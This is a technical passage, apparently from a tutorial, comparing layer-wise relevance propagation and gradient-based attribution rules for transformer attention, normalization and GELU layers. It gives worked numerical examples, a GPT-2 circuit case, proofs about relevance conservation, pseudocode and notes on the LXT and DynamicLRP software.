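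Their attribution method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), changes the backward pass so that the score approximates the effect of perturbing several attention scores together. The part that deals with the softmax works as follows:

1. Run the model forward with the ordinary softmax, so that $f$ and all the activations stay as they are.
2. On the way back, compute the gradient $u_s$ for each attention weight as usual.
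3. Divide the attention scores by a temperature $T = 2$ and apply the softmax again. The new weights $\tilde a_s$ are flatter: large weights shrink and small ones grow.
4. Use the flatter weights in the derivative of the softmax, so that the gradient for $e_s$ becomes $\tilde a_s\sum_{r\ne s}\tilde a_r(u_s - u_r)$.
5. Continue from there to the queries and keys.

The flattening helps because it gives more weight to positions whose values differ from the dominant ones, so fewer of the differences $u_s - u_r$ drop out of the sum.

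With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the output is 0.991. Setting one of the high scores to 0 lowers it by 0.009, and setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.324. Multiplying each attention score by its ordinary gradient gives 0.018 for each high score, or 0.036 in total. With the flatter weights from a temperature of 2, the products are 0.119 each, or 0.237 in total, which is much closer to the joint effect of 0.324. The exact derivative of a softmax at temperature 2 contains a further factor of one half, which would reduce the total to 0.119, still over three times the ordinary figure. The higher temperature reduces the saturation problem but doesn't remove it. In the saturated head with keys 10 and 0, it raises the first key's attribution from 0.0009 to 0.133, while the true effect is 1.

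GIM also freezes the divisor of layer normalization and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. Edin and colleagues say they developed the temperature step empirically, by looking for techniques that matched the effect of joint removal and produced faithful explanations. They chose $T = 2$ from results with one model on two datasets. They also concede that the joint effect isn't always the right target. GIM assumes that every perturbation changes all the interacting attention scores, but if a perturbation would change only one, that score's individual effect is the correct answer.

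### The AH rule

Ali and colleagues avoid the softmax derivative altogether. During the backward pass they treat the attention weights as constants, as they do with the divisor in layer normalization. The head is then a linear layer that maps values to outputs, with the attention weights as its coefficients, and the basic LRP rule becomes the AH rule (for "attention head"):

$$R(v_s) = \sum_t \frac{a_{ts}\,v_s}{\sum_{r} a_{tr}\,v_r}\,R(o_t),$$

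which applies to each entry of the vectors separately. In code, `detach()` is again enough:

$$o_t = \sum_s [\,a_{ts}\,]_{\text{detach()}}\,v_s$$

The LN rule and the AH rule together make up CP-LRP.

In the example with keys 2 and 0, the AH rule gives the two values relevance scores of 2.642 and 0.119, which sum to 2.762. Gradient times input gives the values the same scores. The AH rule only removes the 0.840 that gradient times input assigns to the query and the key.

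The table below compares the scores from both methods with how much the output falls when one of the numbers in the example is set to zero and everything that depends on it, including the softmax, is recomputed.

| Part of the head | Gradient times input | AH rule | Fall in output when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value, 3 | 2.642 | 2.642 | 2.642 |
| Second value, 1 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
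| Query, 1 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.762 |
| First key, 2 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.762 |
| Second key, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AH rule is exactly right for the values. For the query and the first key, gradient times input is too low by almost half, and the AH rule misses the effect entirely. The falls in the last column add up to 4.285, far more than the output, because losing either the query or the first key removes the head's preference for the first position. No method can therefore match every entry in that column and also conserve relevance. The AH rule conserves relevance by assigning all of it to the values.

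Removing a whole position has a different effect, because the softmax redistributes its weight. Without the second position, the output would rise from 2.762 to 3, so that position lowers the output. But the AH rule gives it a positive score of 0.119, because the rule measures what the position contributes at the current weights and doesn't account for the attention it takes from the first position.

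Ali and colleagues tested their AH rule, which freezes the attention weights, and their LN rule for layer normalization, separately and together, on nine datasets of text, molecules and handwritten digits. They started from an empty input, restored the tokens or graph nodes from the highest score to the lowest, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The AH rule alone beat gradient times input on six datasets, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. The LN rule alone beat gradient times input on all nine, by 0.005 to 0.083. Adding the AH rule to the LN rule raised the area on all nine again, but by at most 0.015. On SST-2's film-review sentences, for example, the area was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with the AH rule, 0.907 with the LN rule and 0.908 with both. Most of the benefit of CP-LRP on these models therefore came from the LN rule. This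 fits the algebra, since normalization cancels nearly all the relevance that passes through it, while the attention error varies in sign and is often small.

### Tokens that only direct attention

The zeros in the table for the query and the first key result from a limitation of the AH rule. A token that influences a head only through its attention weights gets no relevance from that head, no matter how much the output depends on those weights.

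This matters in a well-documented GPT-2 mechanism. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studies how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the book to". The right answer is "Anna", the name that occurs only once. The study identifies several groups of heads that work together. Duplicate Token Heads are active at the second "Tom", attend mainly to the first, and write a signal that the name is a repeat. S-Inhibition Heads at the final "to" read from the second "Tom" and write into the queries of the Name Mover Heads. This makes the Name Mover Heads avoid both occurrences of "Tom", so they attend to "Anna" and copy that name to the output.

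When we trace the difference between the logits of "Anna" and "Tom" backward with the AH rule, a Name Mover Head passes its relevance to the values it read, which come mostly from the position of "Anna". Its query receives none, so the S-Inhibition Heads get no relevance for their effect on where it attends. In a Duplicate Token Head, all the relevance goes to the first "Tom", because the value comes from there. The second "Tom" receives none from that head, even though it supplied the query that matched the first.

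An example with invented numbers shows how much the AH rule can miss. Suppose the Name Mover Head attends to only two positions, "Anna" with a value that adds 4 to the logit difference and "Tom" with a value that subtracts 4. Without the inhibition signal, both attention scores are 0, the contributions cancel and the head's output is 0. The signal lowers the attention score of "Tom" to −3, which changes the weights to 0.953 and 0.047 and the output to 3.62. The head's entire preference for "Anna" therefore depends on the signal in its query, but the AH rule assigns 3.81 to "Anna", −0.19 to "Tom" and 0 to the query. If the query contains only the signal, gradient times input assigns it 1.08, which is too low but not zero.

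The second "Tom" may still receive relevance through its own value vector in every head that attends to its position, and through the S-Inhibition Heads' output, which also travels along the residual stream to later layers. The AH rule omits only a token's effect on attention in a particular head, so the change in the token's total score depends on how much of its influence comes through attention. An explanation that highlights only "Anna" correctly shows where the model copies the name from, but not why it predicted "Anna" rather than "Tom".

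Ali and colleagues mention that the queries get zero relevance but don't treat this as a serious drawback. They cite a precedent in LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network in which gates multiply signals, where treating the gates the same way had worked better than gradient methods. Edin and colleagues object that giving the queries no relevance discards "potentially crucial information". *Whose Effect Is It?*, which freezes attention weights during actual interventions, provides some evidence for both views. When it replaced a model's whole hidden state at some point with the state from another prompt, 0.90 of the effect remained with the attention weights frozen. But when it intervened along directions that an optimizer had learned, a side effect outside the intended route ran largely through the attention weights. Frozen weights may therefore be a good approximation for many ordinary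 changes of content but a poor one for changes that redirect attention, such as a repeated name.

But sending relevance back through the softmax has its own risks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes heads whose attention scores are large but similar. The attention looks flat, and a linear approximation around the current scores can badly misjudge the effect of removing an input. For example, if two keys are both 10, the query is 1, and the values are 3 and 1, then the weights are equal and the output is 2. Gradient times input gives the first key a score of 5 and the second −5, although setting either key to zero would change the output by only 1. The two errors cancel, so conservation holds exactly. The AH rule would give both keys a score of zero, which is off by 1 for each key, while gradient times input is off by 4.

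Which error is worse depends on how often GPT-2's heads are in each of these states, which we can't determine from the algebra. Achtibat and colleagues thought that omitting queries and keys was the more serious error, and they designed AttnLRP to propagate part of each head's relevance through the softmax.

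## AttnLRP: relevance through the softmax to queries and keys

AttnLRP keeps the basic rule for linear layers and the LN rule for normalizations. Inside the attention head, it assigns relevance to the attention weights, whereas CP-LRP treats them as constants. Relevance therefore propagates backward through the product of weights and values, then the softmax, then the product of queries and keys.

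### The half rule at weights times values

A head's output $o = \sum_s a_s v_s$ is a sum of products, and Achtibat and colleagues treat the sum and the products separately. The sum is linear, so the basic rule gives each product $a_s v_s$ a share in proportion to its size. Each product then splits its share equally between its two factors, which is the half rule (their name for it is the uniform rule). Leaving out the stabilizer, entry $d$ of the output at position $t$ contributes as follows:

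$$R(a_{ts}) = \sum_d \frac{a_{ts}v_{sd}}{2\,o_{td}}R(o_{td}), \qquad R(v_{sd}) = \sum_t \frac{a_{ts}v_{sd}}{2\,o_{td}}R(o_{td}).$$

AttnLRP justifies the equal split in two ways. One uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Both factors start at zero and are restored one at a time. The product stays at zero until the second factor is restored, so the second factor gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each factor half.

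The other justification uses a Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation of a function around a chosen point. At the actual values of $a$ and $v$, the slope of the product $av$ is $v$ with respect to $a$ and $a$ with respect to $v$. Multiplying each slope by its input and adding the results gives $2av$, twice the product. Removing the surplus evenly leaves each factor with half the product as its share. Without this correction, the basic rule would double the relevance at every such product.

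The Shapley argument is less natural for attention weights than for two independent numbers. Its baseline is a head whose weights are all zero, which a softmax never produces because its weights always sum to one.

In the two-key head of the previous section, the products are 2.642 and 0.119. The half rule assigns 1.321 and 0.060 to the values, 1.381 in total, and the same amounts to the two attention weights.

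### The softmax rule

For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues again take a Taylor expansion at the actual input. With $e_s$ for the attention scores, each weight becomes a linear part plus a remainder:

$$a_r = \sum_s \frac{\partial a_r}{\partial e_s}\,e_s + b_r, \qquad \frac{\partial a_r}{\partial e_s} = a_r(\delta_{rs} - a_s).$$

The remainder $b_r$ is everything that the linear part does not account for. Each attention score now receives a share of $R(a_r)$ in proportion to its term in the linear part. From its own weight, $e_s$ gets $(1-a_s)\,e_s R(a_s)$. From every other weight it gets $-a_s e_s R(a_r)$. Adding these up gives the rule:

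$$R(e_s) = e_s\Big(R(a_s) - a_s\sum_r R(a_r)\Big).$$

In the example, the first attention score is 2 and receives relevance of $2\times(1.321 - 0.881\times 1.381) = 0.210$. The second score is 0, so it receives no relevance. The other 1.171 of the 1.381 that reached the weights goes to the remainders.

This rule is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone, as Arras and colleagues prove. Let $g_s$ be the gradient that arrives at weight $a_s$, so that $R(a_s) = a_s g_s$. Substituting this into the rule gives

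$$R(e_s) = e_s\,a_s\Big(g_s - \sum_r a_r g_r\Big),$$

and the factor after $e_s$ is what ordinary backpropagation computes for the attention score. Here the arriving gradients are 1.5 and 0.5, half of the two values, because of the half rule one step earlier. The gradient for the first score is then $0.881\times(1.5-1.381) = 0.105$, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.210 again.

### Queries times keys

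Each attention score is a sum of products, $e_{ts} = \sum_d q_{td}k_{sd}/\sqrt{64}$, so the half rule applies again. It splits the 0.210 into 0.105 for the query and 0.105 for the first key. The final relevances are 1.321 and 0.060 for the two values, 0.105 for the query, and 0.105 and 0 for the two keys.

All these numbers are fixed fractions of gradient times input, because the half rule halves the gradient at each product and the softmax rule leaves it unchanged. A value has one such product between it and the head's output, so it gets half of its gradient-times-input score. A query or a key has two, so it gets a quarter (0.105 instead of 0.420). For a single head, AttnLRP therefore passes on the same signal at a smaller scale and does not repair the softmax gradient.

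In the repeated-name example, AttnLRP assigns a relevance of 0.27 to the Name Mover Head's query, which received none under the AH rule, and another 0.27 to the key of "Tom". The S-Inhibition Heads therefore receive some relevance, but only a small fraction of the 3.62 that depends on their signal.

The gap is far larger in the saturated head with keys of 10 and 0, where the query and the first key get 0.0002 each for a true effect of 1. Achtibat and colleagues discuss this vanishing gradient and suggest raising the temperature for a softmax at the model's output. They consider the problem avoided inside attention, because the half rule still delivers relevance to the values. Relevance can therefore continue backward through the values, but the queries and keys still get almost none, and they were the reason for leaving CP-LRP.

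### Does the relevance add up?

The example began with 2.762 and ends with 1.591. You and colleagues nevertheless describe the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance locally, while Arras and colleagues say that the softmax rule does not. The formula settles it. Summing the softmax rule over all positions gives

$$\sum_s R(e_s) = \sum_s (e_s - \bar e)\,R(a_s), \qquad \bar e = \sum_r a_r e_r.$$

The two totals agree for all relevances only if every $e_s - \bar e$ equals 1. This is impossible because $\bar e$ is an average of the attention scores, and an average cannot be less than all of them. So Arras and colleagues are right about the softmax, and You and colleagues are right only about the two products. If all the attention scores are equal, their total relevance is zero.

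For the whole head, in the notation of the previous section,

$$R(q) + \sum_s R(k_s) + \sum_s R(v_s) = \tfrac12 R(o) + \tfrac12\,\text{Cov}_a(e,u).$$

With the covariance of 0.420, this is $1.381 + 0.210 = 1.591$. Swapping the two values gives $0.619 - 0.210 = 0.409$, for an output of 1.238. Gradient times input had an error of twice the covariance. AttnLRP conserves the head's relevance only when the covariance equals the output.

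Achtibat and colleagues know that the total shrinks. They treat the remainder $b_r$ as a bias of the softmax, because the softmax still returns $1/N$ for each of $N$ positions when every attention score is zero, much as a linear layer returns its bias for a zero input. LRP has always allowed biases to absorb relevance, so on this accounting the 1.171 is preserved in a hidden input. The statement by You and colleagues holds if one counts that hidden input, but not if conservation means that the token scores sum to $f$.

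The analogy holds for part of the loss. With both attention scores at zero, the head would average its values and produce 2. The weights' half of that is 1.000, and it is fair to say that no query or key caused it. That leaves $1.381 - 1.000 = 0.381$ for the attention scores, and the rule gives them 0.210. The other 0.171 is the error of the straight-line approximation, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is also part of the remainder. In the saturated head, the zero-score share accounts for 1.000 of the weights' 1.500, and the approximation error accounts for nearly all of the remaining 0.5.

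AttnLRP treats layer normalization differently from the softmax, and the comparison is awkward. For layer normalization, it rejects a Taylor expansion at the actual input as "not meaningful" because the remainder would absorb about 99 percent of the relevance. It expands around zero instead, where each normalized entry depends only on its own centred input, so that input receives all of the entry's relevance, which gives the LN rule. AttnLRP justifies the different treatment by noting that normalization returns zero for a zero input and the softmax doesn't. But in the saturated head, the softmax remainder absorbs 99.97 percent of the relevance that reaches the attention weights.

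Why not force the softmax to conserve relevance? Achtibat and colleagues consider three ways of doing so:

- Spread the remainder's relevance evenly over the attention scores. A score of zero can then receive relevance, and the next step back divides by that zero.
- Pass each weight's relevance straight to its own attention score. This runs into the same division. Suppose the second score in the example, which would receive 0.060, is a sum of two products, 5 and −5. With a stabilizer of 0.000001, the products would receive about 300,000 and −300,000.
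- Drop the remainder and divide by the linear part alone. For the second weight the linear part is −0.210, while the weight itself is 0.119. Dividing by a number of the wrong sign would give the first attention score positive relevance for a weight that it pushes down.

The first two also failed in practice. On a passage given to LLaMA 2-7b, they produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP and CP-LRP produced relevances between −4 and 4.

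The loss is also uneven, because each head halves the relevance that passes through its values, while the residual stream passes relevance back undiminished. A contribution from "keys" that passes through the values of two successive heads is a quarter of its size under CP-LRP, whereas "cabinet" also has a route to the verb that avoids attention. Some of the lost relevance returns through queries and keys, but the query's share goes first to the attending position, where the query is computed. All else being equal, AttnLRP therefore gives relatively more relevance to the last token.

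### The case against CP-LRP

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP cannot attribute relevance to the query and key matrices. They argue that this makes the token scores less faithful and prevents CP-LRP from explaining what those matrices do, which matters to anyone scoring internal components.

The AttnLRP paper compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP on a Wikipedia passage about Mount Everest, from which LLaMA 2-7b had to retrieve how high an expedition climbed in 1922. For the correctly predicted digit 3, AttnLRP gave its highest relevance to the right token in the passage. CP-LRP concentrated on the start-of-sequence token and also highlighted words such as "Context" and "attracts". CP-LRP's scores look less plausible, but a heatmap cannot show whether the model was using the start token. Transformers commonly have an attention sink, which is disproportionately high attention to the first position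 (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*). A high relevance score there may be noise, or it may reflect something that the attention heads read.

Their ablation is better evidence. They began with CP-LRP in every layer and substituted the AttnLRP rules for one type of layer at a time. For LLaMA 2, they plotted the model's output as they deleted tokens, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves (larger is better). For the other two models, they checked how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the annotated answer to a question.

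| Model and data | CP-LRP everywhere | AttnLRP rules in attention only | AttnLRP rules everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews (area) | 1.72 | 2.09 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia (area) | 7.85 | 9.49 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions (accuracy) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The middle column is the relevant one for GPT-2, because the further gains in LLaMA 2 and Mixtral come from MLPs that multiply two activations and from layers that route tokens to different sub-networks, both of which GPT-2 lacks. The attention rules alone improved the area for LLaMA 2 by about a fifth. Flan-T5, whose layers are closer to GPT-2's, gained much less.

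For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues use a slower variant of the softmax rule, but when speed matters they recommend bypassing the softmax as CP-LRP does. They recommend this because the difference in faithfulness is minimal in models with only standard attention and MLP layers (6.19 against 6.06 on ImageNet). GPT-2 also has only these layers, though it processes text, and there CP-LRP scores higher than AttnLRP on the annotated-evidence test by Arras and colleagues.

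### Adding a constant to the attention scores

Adding a constant to every attention score does not change the attention weights, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves. But the softmax rule multiplies by the attention score itself, so the constant can change each score's relevance. In the example, raising the scores from 2 and 0 to 3 and 1 leaves the weights and the output unchanged, but the relevance of the two scores moves from (0.210, 0) to (0.315, −0.105). The sum stays at 0.210 because the bracketed terms in the rule sum to zero over the positions.

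GPT-2's key bias $b_k$ produces this kind of shift, by $q\cdot b_k/\sqrt{64}$. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) prove in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* that this bias is redundant. They also replaced the key biases of trained RoBERTa and BART models with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5. The final hidden states stayed the same to within 0.0001, a difference they attribute to rounding. Similar changes to the query or value biases moved entries of the hidden states by up to 100. When they trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, the average test loss was 2.9251 with key biases and 2.9250 without them.

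Since the key bias has no effect on the output, the training data cannot favour one value over another, and the size of the shift in a given head is an accident of training. It would be bad news if token scores depended on it. They don't, provided that the key bias absorbs its share of relevance like any other bias. Suppose that the shift of 1 in the example comes from a key bias of 1:

| Receives relevance | Key bias 0 | Key bias 1 |
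|---|---|---|
| First attention score | 0.210 | 0.315 |
| Second attention score | 0 | −0.105 |
| Query | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| First key | 0.105 | 0.157 |
| Second key | 0 | −0.052 |
| Input from which the model computes the first key | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Input from which the model computes the second key | 0 | 0 |

The query's relevance is unchanged because the two changes cancel when summed. The first key is now 3, with 2 from the input and 1 from the bias, so the input receives two thirds of the 0.157 and the bias absorbs the rest. The second key consists entirely of bias, which absorbs the whole −0.052. The shift therefore distorts the relevance of attention scores and key vectors, but not of the tokens. This distortion matters because AttnLRP is also meant to explain internal components. If an implementation redistributed the bias's share among the inputs, the shift would affect the tokens'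 relevance too.

A second source of shifts does reach the tokens. If the normalized vectors at all positions share a common component, that component also adds a constant to every attention score of a query. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* observes that a constant direction in the input can serve the same function as the bias terms. The constant doesn't affect the model's output, but no bias absorbs the relevance, so the inputs in the example would receive 0.157 and −0.052. Gradient times input has the same defect at four times the size. The size of the common component in GPT-2's heads would have to be measured.

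The query bias $b_q$ adds $b_q\cdot k_s$ to the attention score of position $s$. This term varies with the key, so it can change where a head attends. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in GPT-2-style models a learned query bias helps create the attention sink, together with the first MLP's transformation of the position vectors and the structure of the key matrix. When the bias produces an attention score, AttnLRP sends half of that score's relevance to the key and half to the bias. The bias's half reaches no token, which is reasonable because the bias doesn't come from any token.

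### The order of multiplication

You et al. found another way to change AttnLRP's scores without changing the function. This violates implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same explanation. Their proof uses only $f = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24.

If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ and the output is 24, the half rule first assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, then splits the latter equally, so the relevances are (6, 6, 12). If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are (12, 6, 6). Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 under either grouping, so the difference in relevances comes only from the order of multiplication.

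Gradient times input gives 24 to each of the three inputs. The half rule halves this once for every product between the input and the output, so the result depends on how the multiplication is grouped.

To test this on trained networks, You and colleagues removed the softmax from attention, which leaves a product of queries, keys and values. A network can then compute $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same result. In the first order, relevance passes through one product to reach the values and two to reach the queries. The second order reverses these numbers. They used one single-layer attention network for each order, with shared weights, on MNIST images of handwritten digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. Both networks classified 85 percent of the images correctly.

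The AttnLRP scores of the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, gave identical scores for both networks, as did leave-one-out, which deletes one pixel at a time by setting it to zero. But AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other, and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out in both. Neither method tracked the effect of deleting pixels here, even though Integrated Gradients was invariant across the two networks.

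The objection applies only partly to GPT-2, because the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping. You and colleagues claim only that standard attention may also violate the criterion. Other regroupings are harmless. For instance, multiplying the value matrix by the output matrix in advance combines fixed weights and leaves the number of products between activations unchanged. There is still reason to doubt the fractions themselves. AttnLRP gives queries and keys a quarter of their gradient-times-input score because attention, as usually written, has two products on that route, and the proof shows that such a count can be arbitrary.

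You et al. suggest applying relevance rules to larger attention blocks as single units. Achtibat et al. already derive the rule needed for the three-number example, which splits relevance equally among any number of factors. Applying this rule to the triple product in one step gives each input a relevance of 8.

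## Activation functions, biases and the one-pass implementation

Gradient times input also goes wrong in GPT-2's MLPs, which repairs to normalization and attention do not address. Even the smallest model passes 3,072 numbers per position through an activation function in each block. Two methods can therefore produce different scores because they treat the MLP differently, even in a comparison meant to test how they treat attention.

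### GELU and the identity rule

GPT-2's activation function is GELU, which multiplies its input by a gate:

$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The gate is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones. (GPT-2 approximates $\Phi$ by a formula that changes the numbers below only in the third decimal.)

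Let $\varphi$ be the normal density, which is the derivative of $\Phi$. If the gradient at the output is 1, gradient times input gives the input a score of

$$x\,\text{GELU}'(x) = x\,\Phi(x) + x^2\varphi(x).$$

The first term is the output, and the second is a surplus that comes from the slope of the gate. At $x=-1$, the output is −0.159 and the surplus is 0.242, so the gradient-times-input score is +0.083. This positive score indicates that the neuron raises $f$, but the neuron lowers it by 0.159.

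| Input | GELU output | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | 0.036 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.083 |
| −0.5 | −0.154 | −0.066 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 3.036 |

For GELU, gradient times input has the wrong sign for every input below about −0.75, where the function slopes downward. It exceeds GELU's output by at most 0.294, and the excess approaches zero for large positive or negative inputs. ReLU doesn't have this problem because its gate is either 0 or 1 and has no slope.

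The identity rule passes the relevance of the output to the input unchanged. As with the LN rule, `detach()` is enough to implement it:

$$y = x\,[\,\Phi(x)\,]_{\text{detach()}}$$

The gradient is now $\Phi(x)$, so gradient times input is −0.159 at $x=-1$. Arras and colleagues prove the same result for any activation function $g$ that acts on single numbers, with $g(x)/x$ as the frozen gate.

Because GELU(0) is 0, this score is also exactly how much the neuron's output would change if an experimenter set its input to zero. One step further back the rule is less reliable. Suppose that the input of −1 is the sum of 2 from one token and −3 from another:

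| Contribution | Gradient times input | Identity rule | Output with it minus output without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.167 | 0.317 | −0.155 |
| −3 | 0.250 | −0.476 | −2.113 |

Each method gets one sign wrong. The contribution of 2 moves the neuron from −3, where GELU is nearly zero, down into GELU's dip. The identity rule treats GELU as a straight line through zero, so it can't represent this drop. It gets the sign of the −3's much larger effect right but underestimates its size by a factor of more than four. Without the −3, the gate would open almost completely, but the rule holds the gate fixed and so gives a token no credit for opening or closing it. The AH rule similarly gives no credit to tokens that affect only the attention weights.

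### What the biases absorb

Even a method that conserves relevance at every layer won't produce token scores that sum exactly to GPT-2's logit difference, because some of the relevance goes to biases. In the two-input linear layer from the beginning, the contributions are 6 and −2, and the rest of the network halves the output. With a bias of 1 added, $z = 5$ and $f = 2.5$. The inputs still receive 3 and −1, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the bias.

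A bias can also absorb more than the whole output. If a hidden neuron receives 1 from its input and −2 from its bias, it outputs −0.159. The identity and linear rules together assign 0.159 to the input and −0.317 to the bias.

Some of GPT-2's biases have the same effect for every text. For example, the learned shift of the final normalization adds a fixed amount to the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A value bias adds the same vector to a head's output wherever the head attends, because the attention weights sum to one. It seems right to credit no token with these contributions, but the token scores then explain $f$ minus the biases' share, and that share can vary from text to text as the frozen quantities change.

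With the divisors, attention weights and gates all frozen, the model is linear in its input vectors and biases taken together. So for CP-LRP the accounts balance exactly:

$$f = \sum_t x_t\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} + \sum_b b\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b},$$

where the second sum runs over all biases and learned shifts, and both gradients come from the modified backward pass.

This gives a way to test an implementation. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the model's biases to zero, after which the token scores should sum to the logit. In GPT-2, the normalization shifts also have to be zero, and the scores have to include the position vectors. The altered model will probably predict nonsense, but that doesn't matter for a test of arithmetic. One can also keep the biases and add up both sums in the formula. Double precision makes it easier to tell a programming error from rounding.

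The test catches a forgotten identity rule, because the surplus from GELU's gate generally shows up in the total. It doesn't work for AttnLRP, whose softmax rule loses relevance even when the code is correct. For AttnLRP, one can instead check that each head's value vectors, with their biases included, receive exactly half the relevance of the head's output. Neither test measures how faithful the attributions are to the model.

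### The recipe for GPT-2

All the rules so far change the gradient at only a few places. A program can therefore run one forward pass with those changes in place, run one ordinary backward pass, and multiply the resulting gradient by the input, instead of calculating relevance layer by layer.

The half rule needs one more trick, because neither factor of the product is constant. Arras and colleagues detach half of the product. For a product $ab$ with relevance $R = ab\,g$, where $g$ is the gradient at the product, write

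$$\widehat{ab} = \tfrac12 ab + [\,\tfrac12 ab\,]_{\text{detach()}} = ab,$$

$$a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = a\cdot\tfrac12 b\,g = \tfrac12 R, \qquad b\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = b\cdot\tfrac12 a\,g = \tfrac12 R.$$

The first line shows that the forward pass is unchanged, and the second shows that each factor gets half the relevance. AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is already gradient times input, so the softmax needs no change.

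In the pseudocode below, `linear` stands for the weight matrix and bias GPT-2 uses at that point. In each head, a position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The 8 is the square root of the head dimension, 64.

```
half(p) = 0.5*p + detach(0.5*p)
norm(h) = scale * (h - mean(h)) / detach(sqrt(var(h) + eps)) + shift

x = token vectors + position vectors
h = x
for each block:
    q, k, v = linear(norm(h))

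    if CP-LRP:
        A = detach(softmax(q·k / 8))
        o = A·v
    if AttnLRP:
        A = softmax(half(q·k) / 8)
        o = half(A·v)

    h = h + linear(o)
    z = linear(norm(h))
    h = h + linear(z * detach(gate(z)))    # gate(z) = GELU(z)/z

f = logit("are") - logit("is")             # computed from norm(h)
backward(f)
score[t] = sum over d of x[t,d] * gradient[t,d]
```

Removing every `detach` and replacing `half(p)` with `p` gives plain gradient times input. CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ only in the two lines for attention, so it is easy to switch one rule at a time and see which changes the scores. The same backward pass also gives the relevance of any head output or MLP neuron, which is its activation multiplied by its gradient.

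### Software

AttnLRP's original library, LXT, replaced PyTorch's backward function at every layer and computed the relevances explicitly. Arras and colleagues timed AttnLRP in their own one-pass toolbox, LRPx, against the version of LXT available in February 2025. Over 1,000 sentences and two types of GPU, LRPx's median speed-up was between 1.83 and 1.98 times on BERT-base and between 1.54 and 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B. They didn't report a figure for GPT-2.

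LXT has since adopted the faster approach. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* recommends it for most users and credits it to Arras and colleagues. The library keeps the explicit version for people who want to study the rules. The function `monkey_patch` modifies the model's code, and the user then runs the backward pass and multiplies the gradient by the input. AttnLRP is the default for GPT-2, and CP-LRP is optional.

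LXT's *Quickstart* warns that GPT-2 is tricky to explain because its logits are mostly negative, which can flip the signs of a heatmap, especially for short prompts. Suppose "are" has a logit of −100 and "is" has a logit of −102. The model gives "are" the higher probability, but if we explain only its logit, the relevances, including those of the biases, have to add up to −100. The problem is artificial, since adding 200 to every logit would make both positive without changing any probabilities.

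To fix this, LXT starts the backward pass with 1 at the chosen logit and $-1/N$ at each of the others, where $N$ is the vocabulary size. The explained quantity is then almost exactly the chosen logit minus the average logit. LXT describes this as equivalent to explaining the softmax output, but that is only loosely true because the gradient of a probability weights the other logits by their own probabilities, not equally. Explaining the difference between the "are" and "is" logits avoids the problem altogether.

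LXT also offers CP-LRP as an alternative to contrastive explanations, citing Arras and colleagues. But they explained logit differences throughout, so negative logits can't be why CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP in their GPT-2 results.

The GPT-2 example in LXT multiplies the gradient by the token vectors alone. The model adds the position vectors later, so the heatmap omits their share of the relevance. This is defensible for measuring the relevance of words, but it would make the zero-bias test fail.

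LXT needs new code for a model with an unfamiliar layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) presents DynamicLRP, a framework meant to avoid this by defining rules for tensor operations such as addition, multiplication and softmax. Models contain many kinds of layer, but these layers combine a fairly small set of operations. With rules for 47 types of operation, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the computation graphs of 15 models, including all 885 in GPT-2.

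The difficulty with working at this level is that PyTorch stores only what it needs for gradients. The derivative of a sum with respect to each addend is 1, so PyTorch doesn't keep the addends, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP handles this as follows:

1. When it reaches an addition, it creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward without dividing the relevance.
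2. It records each operation it passes until it finds one with a stored activation.
3. From that activation it recomputes the missing addends by running the recorded operations forward.
4. It divides the relevance at the addition and applies the recorded operations' relevance rules to catch up.

On a vision transformer, this method processed 9.74 images per second, compared with 6.02 for the tested AttnLRP implementation and 59.89 for gradient times input. It used 1.6 GB of memory, compared with 0.96 GB for AttnLRP.

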